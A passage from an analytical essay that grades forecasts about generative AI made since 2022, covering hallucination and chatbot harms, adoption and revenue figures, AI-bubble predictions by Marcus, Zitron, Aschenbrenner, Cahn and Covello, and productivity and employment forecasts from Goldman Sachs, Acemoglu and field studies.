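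Marcus's WIRED prediction was the easy kind, though it was less obvious when he made it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He had to guess that enough vulnerable people would soon be confiding in chatbots. His forecast about misinformation was the harder kind, and by his own account he overestimated the effects. Willison made the opposite mistake when he hoped one famous case would deter lawyers, because their use of AI grew faster than their caution.

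The boosters made the opposite mistake with their deadlines. Altman, Suleyman and Habib correctly predicted that developers could make hallucination rarer, and citations have improved a lot, but they wrongly expected the problem to end, or stop mattering, within one or two years. The skeptics' forecast that it would persist was easier to get right, since one remaining kind of error is enough to confirm it. Still, their forecast was more useful to a lawyer in 2023 who needed to know whether to check every citation.

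Skeptics and boosters disagreed less about harms than about errors. At the Economic Club, the moderator asked Suleyman about disinformation, cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. He said he was "very worried", and a few sentences later he predicted the end of hallucination. He gave no date or threshold for the harms, so his worry cannot be scored as a prediction.

Marcus came closer to giving a number for deaths. In April 2023 he expected more incidents like the Belgian one, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". Eight lawsuits against one company is far fewer, but they cover only families who knew about the conversations and decided to sue. Estimating the real number would require comparing people who confide in chatbots with similar people who don't.

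## Predictions about adoption, revenue and a bubble

In the title of an August 2023 essay, Marcus asked what would happen if generative AI, the software that produces text, images and code, turned out to be a dud. He predicted that nobody would solve hallucination soon, and argued that if companies couldn't trust what LLMs wrote, they might never pay enough to justify the sums investors were putting in. In 2024 other skeptics made similar arguments, and newspapers began to ask whether AI was a bubble, in which investors pay far more for companies than the companies will ever earn.

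Skeptics often combined three claims: few people would use generative AI, it would earn little revenue, and companies were investing more in it than its revenue could repay. The third can be true even if the first two are false. Airlines, for example, carry billions of passengers a year and take in huge sums, but competition can push fares so low that their investors do badly. *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes this comparison and argues that competition would also push down the prices companies charge to rent out AI chips.

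| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Zitron, March 2024 | AI has "three quarters to prove itself" before a collapse | End of 2024 | Wrong |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | One big technology company could plausibly be earning $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Wrong |
| David Cahn, June 2024 | AI revenue falls about $500 billion short of paying for a year's chips | None | Open |
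| Jim Covello, June 2024 | Investors' enthusiasm "may begin to fade" unless important uses become more apparent | June to December 2025 | Not checkable |
| Jim Covello, June 2024 | Big technology companies will keep spending heavily on AI until the economy weakens | None | Right so far |
| Ed Zitron, July 2024 | Generative AI has "no mass-market utility" | Already true in 2024 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, August 2024 | The bubble will probably collapse | End of 2024 | Wrong |
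| Gary Marcus, August 2024 | OpenAI "could wind up being seen as the WeWork of AI" | None | Open |

### How many people use it

The claim that few people would use generative AI was wrong. Zitron, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, made it most plainly in *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, although he was comparing AI with cloud computing and smartphones. Covello, the head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, said in the bank's *Gen AI* (2024) that eighteen months had passed without "one truly transformative" application. His team had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than a person, but at six times the cost.

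ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year and has 1.2 billion now. Covello later cited a Stanford study in which 53% of consumers had adopted generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release, according to Placera's *AI Revenue May Jump Fivefold to $200 Billion as Spending Race Intensifies*. He called the growth "spectacular". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *At some point you've got to make money* that Covello had openly conceded this part of the argument by June 2026.

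Ed Zitron kept underestimating demand. Google set a target of 500 million Gemini users, and he wrote that it was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive. Gemini had reached 750 million users by the end of the year, according to *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, a review of his forecasts by the programmer Dan Luu. The review is hostile to Zitron, but that doesn't affect the user count.

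Use by companies is harder to measure. US Census Bureau surveys that Goldman Sachs charted in mid-2024 showed low average use across American firms, higher use in information and professional services, and only a modest rise expected over the next six months. In such surveys, a bank where one team tries a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centre around one. Companies' spending on AI gives a better idea of how much they use it.

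### How much it earns

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, added up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Date | Combined run rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
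| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |

Wall Street analysts underestimated AI revenue. In August 2024, *Burst Damage* (Zitron, 2024) quoted a Barclays summary of their forecasts, which had the big technology companies earning only about $20 billion a year from AI by 2026. Microsoft alone has since reported an annual AI revenue run rate of $37 billion.

Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At (2026), objects that more than 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, which pays for computing partly with investors' money. This is a fair objection to adding Microsoft's figure to OpenAI's. But the research group Exponential View removed such double counting and still estimated the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Some of the remaining customers are startups that also spend investors' money, so part of the revenue would disappear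 if that funding stopped. Even so, the claim that generative AI would not earn much revenue was wrong.

The latest quarterly figures confirm the level of revenue but suggest that growth is slowing. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's revenue run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026).

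### One company or the whole industry

Among the boosters, Aschenbrenner made the most specific revenue forecast. He thought a single big technology company could plausibly reach a run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. People who remember the figure without "single" will grade it differently:

| Reading | Run rate in mid-2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One established technology company | $37 billion at Microsoft, the largest disclosed | Wrong |
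| Any one company | $65 billion at Anthropic, reportedly, at the end of July | Wrong |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $105 billion in August | About right |
| The whole industry | About $175 billion in June | Right |

Google doesn't publish its total AI revenue, so the first row is a little uncertain. The two leading AI companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only its own share of sales through partners. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September had counted partners' sales in full, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Even with partners' sales counted in full, neither company had reached $100 billion.

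Aschenbrenner's growth assumption was more accurate than his prediction of a $100 billion revenue run rate by mid-2026. He started from a run rate of about $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed that it would double every six months. That trend gives $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly Anthropic's $65 billion, and reaches $100 billion only in December 2026, later than he predicted. The close match is partly luck, because the $2 billion was OpenAI's revenue.

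His prediction may soon come true, though late. If Anthropic's revenue grows by another 47% this quarter, the company will take in about $25 billion, a run rate of $100 billion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected AI to become "the biggest revenue driver for America's largest corporations" (quoted in Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). That is still a long way off at Microsoft, where AI brings in roughly a tenth of revenue.

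### Dates for a crash

In August 2024, shortly after sending WIRED an essay predicting that the bubble would collapse in 2025, Marcus decided he had been too cautious. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent* (2024), he wrote that the collapse would come in "days or weeks from now, not months", and probably before the end of the year. The bubble did not collapse in 2024 or 2025.

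His reasons held up better than his dates. He thought OpenAI had huge losses, high staff costs and no technical advantage to keep out competitors, who were catching up. In September 2024 he was surprised that investors valued such a company at $150 billion (Mind Matters, 2024). OpenAI did lose its lead. Anthropic now has the higher-ranked model and, by the companies' own reports, more revenue. But the market grew so quickly that OpenAI still became much more valuable, and by June 2026 investors valued it at close to $1 trillion.

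Marcus also compared OpenAI with WeWork, an office-rental company that raised $22.2 billion and then collapsed. The sociologist Mark Carrigan thought this overstated, because OpenAI had a remarkable product while WeWork presented ordinary office space as a technology business. But Carrigan (2024), in *Will OpenAI go the way of WeWork?*, took the financial part of the comparison seriously. In 2026 Marcus wrote that his projection, which he dated to 2023, had been for "someday" and was looking stronger. Because the projection had no deadline, a bankruptcy could still prove it right however many good years came first.

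Zitron's forecast in March 2024 gave AI three quarters to prove itself. That August he wrote that he stood by it but that attaching dates was not "super useful". He said instead that the bubble would have popped when the major cloud companies publicly and significantly cut their spending on generative AI, or when OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed, which could include a sale on bad terms. This definition is useful because outsiders can check it, and neither event has happened. The big cloud companies have raised their spending, and on 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026).

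Zitron also listed warning signs of a collapse, such as price rises, layoffs and trouble at smaller AI companies. He thought one had already appeared when Google hired the leaders of the chatbot company Character.AI and paid its investors $2.5 billion. Such events happen in young industries whether or not a collapse is coming, so they were weak evidence of one. His claim that AI would hurt the biggest technology companies also failed. By Luu's figures, 2025 revenue grew 15% at Google's parent company, 17% at Microsoft and 22% at Meta, which Zitron had called "kind of a dying company" in 2024.

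In *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, Zitron wrote that to last more than two years, OpenAI would have to raise more money than any startup in history, cut its costs enormously and find uses for AI that nobody had yet imagined. He said he was not predicting certain collapse. OpenAI was still in business when the two years ended in July 2026. Luu argues that this kind of forecast gives readers very little information, because everyone already expected OpenAI to lose money, and a company that loses money must either raise more or fail.

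Zitron doubted that OpenAI could raise enough money mainly because nobody had ever raised that much. The largest funding round he could find in the previous decade was the $14 billion that the Chinese payments company Ant Group raised in 2018. Anthropic's share sale was almost six times as large. The lack of a precedent meant that the sum would be a record, but it didn't show how much investors were willing to pay.

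Zitron was right that OpenAI would keep losing money. In late 2024 it was spending $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Godot Isn't Making it* (2024). In the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or about $2.09 spent per dollar of revenue. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, but they suggest that two years of rapid growth have barely improved the ratio. The loss in that quarter alone was more than the $10 billion that Zitron, in Where's Your Ed At's *The Subprime AI Crisis* (2024), had thought OpenAI needed to raise to survive.

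Covello said, more cautiously, that enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. It didn't fade in that time, but the forecast is too loose to grade because he could say that programming tools were an important use. He also warned that "bubbles can take a long time to burst" and advised investors to hold on to chipmakers, utilities and the large cloud companies in the meantime.

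In the June 2024 interview, Covello said he thought the cloud companies had "no choice" but to compete, and he did not expect them to cut back until the economy entered a tougher period. He has been right so far. Lichtenberg writes that Covello wrongly predicted that weak share prices would force the companies to spend less, but in the interview Covello said nearly the opposite.

AI shares did fall in autumn 2026. By 5 November the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). By contrast, Covello put the Nasdaq's fall after the dot-com boom at around 70%. The Nasdaq's October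 record also counts against Marcus's later prediction that people would remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble", though he allowed that valuations might rise before they fell.

### Whether revenue can repay the investment

It is still unclear whether revenue can repay what companies are investing in AI, which was the question the more careful skeptics cared about most. Cahn expected AI to create a huge amount of value, and thought that if he was right about overspending, the harm would fall "primarily" on investors.

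His calculation has three steps:

1. Take Nvidia's yearly revenue from AI chips, which was about $150 billion by his estimate.
2. Double it, because chips are only half the cost of a data centre. The rest is energy, buildings, generators and so on.
3. Double it again, because the companies that use the chips need a 50% margin of their own.

This gives $600 billion, the revenue that one year's chips must generate over their working lives. Cahn generously assumed that the large technology companies would each bring in up to $10 billion a year, which left a gap of about $500 billion. OpenAI, which had most of the industry's revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year.

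A rough version of Cahn's calculation for 2026 can start from investment in data centres and equipment. IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out* puts this year's spending by the five largest cloud companies at about $800 billion. Doubling that for the users' margin gives $1.6 trillion, which is somewhat too high because not all the spending is for AI. The industry earns up to $200 billion a year, so skeptics can point out that the gap between actual and required revenue has grown from $500 billion to about $1.4 trillion. Boosters can reply that revenue is now a larger share of the required amount. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was less than 1% of the amount Cahn calculated, while the industry's revenue now is about 12% of the new one.

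How much a data centre has to earn depends heavily on how long its chips last. If a company spends $100 billion on one and wants a 10% yearly return, it has to earn about $23 billion a year after running costs over a six-year useful life. Over four years, that rises to about $32 billion a year. Cahn expected Nvidia's rapid improvements to make older chips lose value quickly.

Cahn warned in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) that companies were building too much capacity. So far there is little sign of a glut. A glut would make computing power cheap, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit in the second, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

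Prices are the other large uncertainty. Covello argued in 2024 that AI might stay too expensive to be worth using, because Nvidia had no real competitors. Marcus now argues nearly the opposite. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are fighting price wars while paying for ever larger data centres, because they are all building "more or less the same product". He adds that American companies are turning to cheaper Chinese models. If he is right, customers will get AI cheaply and the companies that built it will earn poor returns. OpenAI's large operating loss fits this argument well, but Anthropic's loss is smaller than it would suggest.

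IEEE ComSoc also reports an estimate, based on a Brookings Institution analysis, that new data centres would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return, compared with at most $200 billion for the industry today. The estimate assumes that companies finish 183 gigawatts of new data centres by 2032 at a total cost of about $7.5 trillion, or $8.2 billion for a typical 200-megawatt site.

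Reaching that figure requires revenue to grow by an average of 63% a year for six years. You and Bye describe how growth might slow as the industry matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% a year and finally to 20% to 30%. The table applies that pattern to an industry earning $200 billion in 2026, with 25% as the final rate, and compares it with a version that skips the year of tripling:

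| Year | Growth slows from tripling | Growth slows from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| 2027 | $600 billion | $400 billion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $600 billion |
| 2030 | $2.3 trillion | $940 billion |
| 2032 | $3.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

Whether revenue triples for one more year therefore determines whether it ends up nearly sufficient or less than half of what is needed. If the industry is earning about $600 billion by the end of 2027, the investment could plausibly pay off, but at $400 billion that would be much harder. If growth slowed, companies would probably build fewer data centres and so need less revenue, but they couldn't recover what they had already spent.

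In 2024 two of Covello's colleagues, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, expected the spending to pay off eventually. Rangan's main reason was that rich companies with cheap capital and many customers were leading it. That reason is weaker now, because this year's $800 billion of spending is more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow, so they must borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, roughly 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its share sale helps pay for these, but also adds to the investment it has to earn back.

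Revenue alone cannot show whether the investment in AI is justified, since a company can sell more by charging less than its costs. Several years of operating profit at AI companies, after they pay for computing and for training new models, would be better evidence. If cloud companies wrote off data centres early, or if customers left when prices rose to cover costs, that would be strong evidence against the investment. Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter, so outsiders will be able to check some of this.

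Covello thinks the outcome depends on whether the companies that buy AI make or save money with it. He told Goldman's podcast in June 2026 that in many ways they were losing more on it than two years earlier. Lichtenberg also cites an MIT study in which 95% of organisations reported no return on their AI pilots. However, a few heavy users can account for most of the revenue even when many companies' pilots fail. George Lee, Covello's more optimistic colleague, expects total spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion. He argues that taking over existing companies' profits would not be enough to repay it, so AI would have to create new economic activity.

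## Predictions about productivity and jobs

If AI has to create new economic activity to repay its cost, as George Lee argues, the effect should eventually appear in productivity. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers get more equipment or when an economy produces more from the same workers and equipment. Economists call the second a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). In 2023 and 2024 several economists forecast how much generative AI would add to labour productivity or TFP, and the largest central forecast was more than ten times the smallest.

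### The forecasts on one scale

Twelve days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They used a US database that describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations and rates their difficulty from 1 to 7. They assumed that AI could do 13 of 39 kinds of work activity up to difficulty 4, which includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building, but could not replace outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, AI could take over a quarter of all work in the United States.

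Hatzius and colleagues then assumed that a job would probably disappear if AI could do at least half of it. Such jobs employed 7% of American workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive work elsewhere. Another 63% would keep their jobs and get more done. They based the size of that gain on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity had grown 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. They estimated that AI would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, about as much as the electric motor and the personal computer had each added.

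The ten-year period in the forecast by Hatzius and colleagues begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, which people who quote the forecast often leave out. The electric motor and the personal computer each took about 20 years to reach that level of adoption. Hatzius and colleagues also considered the effect too uncertain to include in Goldman Sachs's own economic forecasts. In a later forecast, the bank expected AI to start having a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034.

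"The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth," a 2023 Goldman Sachs report, estimated that generative AI could "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation" worldwide. This figure, the report's most famous, is easy to misread because it adds up parts of jobs. For example, if AI can do a quarter of the work of four people, that counts as one full-time job exposed, even though all four may stay employed.

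McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040. With all other automation included, the range was 0.2 to 3.3 points, wide enough to support both skeptics and boosters. In a Brookings essay that May, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek supposed that AI might make information workers 30% more productive over a decade or two. If such work is 60% of the economy, productivity across the whole economy would rise by 0.6 × 30%, or 18%.

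In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Daron Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most about 0.66% over ten years. Comparing this estimate with the others requires converting it to labour productivity. A more productive economy also invests more in equipment, so in standard growth theory labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a share of about 0.6, the gain is at most about 0.66 / 0.6 = 1.1%.

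| Forecast | Added labour productivity growth a year | Total after ten years | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points (range 0.3 to 3.0) | 16% (3% to 34%) | Ten years after half of businesses adopt |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 0.8 to 1.7 points | 9% to 18% | 2033 to 2043 |
| McKinsey, 2023, generative AI alone | 0.1 to 0.6 points | 1% to 6% | 2040 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.1 points | About 1.1% | 2034 |

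All four are open, and the earliest deadline is seven years away.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's method rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some existing tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. He filled in the numbers as follows:

1. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had estimated which tasks LLMs and related software could speed up. Weighted by value, they come to 19.9% of the economy.
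2. A study of computer vision had found that only 23% of the tasks such systems could do would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu applied that share to all AI, so 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. In one study, call-centre agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. In another, people with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. He took the average, a labour saving of 27%.
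4. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving is about 14.4%.
5. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

In his April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu assumed a slightly larger saving and arrived at 0.71%. He thought even this might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains would have to come from tasks that depend on context and have no objective measure of success. This is close to Wiblin's point that models improve fastest where a computer can check their work.

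Changing one input at a time shows where the gap with Goldman Sachs comes from:

| Calculation | Share of economy | Cost saving | TFP gain | Labour productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 1.1% |
| Without the 23% limit | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| With Goldman's share of tasks | 25% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 6% |
| Goldman's own forecast | 25% | | | 16% |

Acemoglu and Goldman nearly agree on how much work AI could do, at 19.9% and 25% respectively. Acemoglu's 23% limit alone cuts his productivity estimate by a factor of more than four. The rest of the gap, a factor of less than three, comes from Goldman's assumption of larger gains for each worker.

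The 23% is also the least certain number in Acemoglu's calculation. It comes from computer vision, where companies often had to pay for single-purpose systems, whereas an LLM already handles many tasks and its price has fallen steeply. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reworked Acemoglu's framework with a wider range of occupations and an adoption timeline modelled on the web and cloud computing. It put the gain at 1.5% by 2035, which is higher than Acemoglu's figure but a tenth of Goldman's.

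The predicted saving per task has held up better. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs found that companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks reported a median gain of around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. That is near Acemoglu's estimate of 27%, but the median may be too high because companies with disappointing results have less reason to publish them.

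Acemoglu's formula counts only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it leaves out any gains from faster research or new products. A reader who expects this year's AI results in mathematics to spread to chemistry or medicine has good reason to predict a gain above 0.66%, though nobody has yet measured such a spillover.

### A bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson also has a bet on productivity with Robert Gordon, an economist who thinks the great inventions are behind us. They made it before ChatGPT appeared, so it falls outside the period graded here, but it's the only forecast in this debate that is being scored as new data come in. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author and business partner, writes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on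 average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon had pointed out that growth averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the figures every quarter. From the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, productivity grew at 2.1% a year, according to BLS (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which brings the average to about 2.2%. With 13 quarters left, this is how the decade would end at different rates of growth:

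| Growth a year from now to the end of 2029 | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6% | Gordon |
| 1.1% | 1.8% | Too close to call |
| 1.5% | 1.9% | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2% | 2.2% | Brynjolfsson |

To win, Gordon now needs productivity growth to fall below the weak rate he cited for the 2010s. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning, which looks low now. In March 2026 the BLS lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Further revisions could still narrow Brynjolfsson's lead. The BLS first reported 2.8% growth for the last quarter of 2025 and later cut it to 1.8%, according to Used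 Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

Brynjolfsson hasn't claimed victory, and if he wins, it will be hard to tell how much language models contributed. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who has worked with him, notes that productivity growth has run at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s by his figures. But the acceleration began when spending on AI was still small, and it followed a pandemic surge in new businesses and job changes. McAfee quotes another of Brynjolfsson's collaborators, Daniel Rock, who thinks the statistics now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them.

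### What happened when researchers measured it

An experiment can isolate one of the many causes that affect national averages. METR ran the best-known experiment on programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's early-2025 models.

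The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts also expected savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The result applies to skilled people working on code they knew very well, with tools that are now nearly two years old. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in early 2026 that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. Many developers had also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the largest gains. The finding that people misjudge how much time AI saves them is more durable, and it is a reason for caution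 about company surveys like the one behind Goldman's 30%.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including programmers, accountants and journalists. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours and compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. Their earnings and hours had not changed, and the data were good enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1% in either direction.

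The 3% gain that Danish workers reported is far below the 14% to 40% in the studies that Acemoglu used. The researchers in those studies chose tasks that suited AI, while the Danish workers reported on their whole working week. Multiplying a task-level gain by the share of the week spent on such tasks gives a figure much closer to 3%. Acemoglu's forecast is so small because he takes the same step.

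### Young workers and unemployment

The Danish comparison follows people who have jobs, so it can't detect companies that stop hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using payroll records for millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it.

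The obvious alternative explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies corrected their pandemic hiring. The researchers compared jobs within the same company to rule out shocks that hit a whole company, and the gap remained. That comparison would not rule out a shock that hit only junior office jobs. The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline, which began in late 2022, when very few companies were using language models.

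A fall of that size would barely show in national figures. If two million young people worked in the most exposed occupations and 13% of those jobs disappeared, the loss would be 260,000 jobs, equal to about 0.15% of an American labour force of about 170 million.

National labor figures show little disruption. In mid-2025 Goldman Sachs found that job growth, wages, unemployment and layoffs in industries exposed to AI differed little from those elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025). Unemployment was about 3.6% when ChatGPT came out. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, though payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

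Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals a month nationwide. The count depends on what companies choose to announce. Some executives may blame AI for cuts that weak sales caused, while others may not mention AI's role.

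These figures are consistent with the forecast by Hatzius and colleagues, who expected most displaced workers to find other jobs and the main effects to come after widespread adoption. The figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. Altman once said that "a lot of jobs will go away", but he gave no number or date. Syverson, who quotes the remark, adds that Altman has since tried to walk it back.

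### Programmers

Goldman Sachs's 2023 ranking of occupations is one of the few forecasts about programmers specific enough to check. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could do 46% of office and administrative work, 44% of legal work and 29% of computing and mathematical work. That put computing only slightly above farming, fishing and forestry, at 28%, and the average for all work, at 25%.

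This prediction was wrong. Language models have gone furthest in programming. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic is an extreme case, but Goldman itself found in 2026 that software was one of the two areas with the largest measured gains. The method probably failed because it rated tasks by how hard they are for people and ignored how easily a computer can check the result.

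Even a large saving of time doesn't determine how many programmers keep their jobs. Fortune presented Goldman's 30% gain as 30% of software work "vanishing". But someone who produces 30% more in an hour needs 23% fewer hours for the same output, and the output may grow. As Syverson explains, lower costs mean lower prices, and customers then buy more:

employment after = employment before × growth in demand × hours needed per unit

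If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI does 90% of that work, each piece of software needs 64% of the hours it did before. Employment then falls by 36% if demand for software doesn't change, but by only 4% if demand rises by 50%, because 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96. Forecasts about programmers' jobs therefore depend mostly on assumptions about demand, which few forecasters discuss.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had kept growing. This is consistent with employers still needing people to decide what to build and to check the result, but needing fewer people to do the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn.

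### Why national statistics cannot decide yet

Productivity growth varies too much for the effect Acemoglu predicted, about 0.1 points a year, to stand out. By the BLS's March 2026 figures, growth was −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. It was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* finds that projecting the next five years' growth from the previous five misses by 0.86 points on average.

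Even if AI raised productivity growth by as much as Goldman predicted, the effect would be hard to confirm. Suppose that growth without AI would be 1.5%, so that Goldman's forecast implies 3.0% and Acemoglu's implies 1.6%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and are as large as EPI found, a five-year average of exactly 3.0% would be only about 2.3 times as likely under Goldman's forecast as under Acemoglu's. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely would then give Goldman's about a 70% chance of being the right one.

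The boom in data-centre building also makes labour productivity harder to interpret. RAND warns that a surge of investment can raise it for a while without any improvement in technology, because each worker has more capital. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is what Acemoglu forecast, removes this effect, but the figures are published late. The BLS released its 2025 TFP figures by industry only on 20 November 2026, in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*.

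Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Rock describe a further problem they call the productivity J-curve. Companies have to retrain staff and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology, and national accounts record the cost of this effort but not its value. If a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from serving customers to reorganising the business around AI, its measured output falls by about 10% while its hours stay the same. Its productivity appears to drop, although those ten people are building something useful. Later the firm benefits from the reorganisation, which nobody counted as an investment, and its productivity appears to grow faster than it really does.

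The J-curve is a plausible mechanism, but it lets boosters treat a rise in measured productivity as evidence that AI is working and the lack of one as a sign that the benefits are still coming. Syverson and his co-authors found that for other technologies the period of understated growth could last well over a decade. Brynjolfsson's bet sets a deadline for AI's benefits. Like other boosters, he expects them to arrive much faster than those of electricity, which took about 30 years, according to Marketplace (2025).

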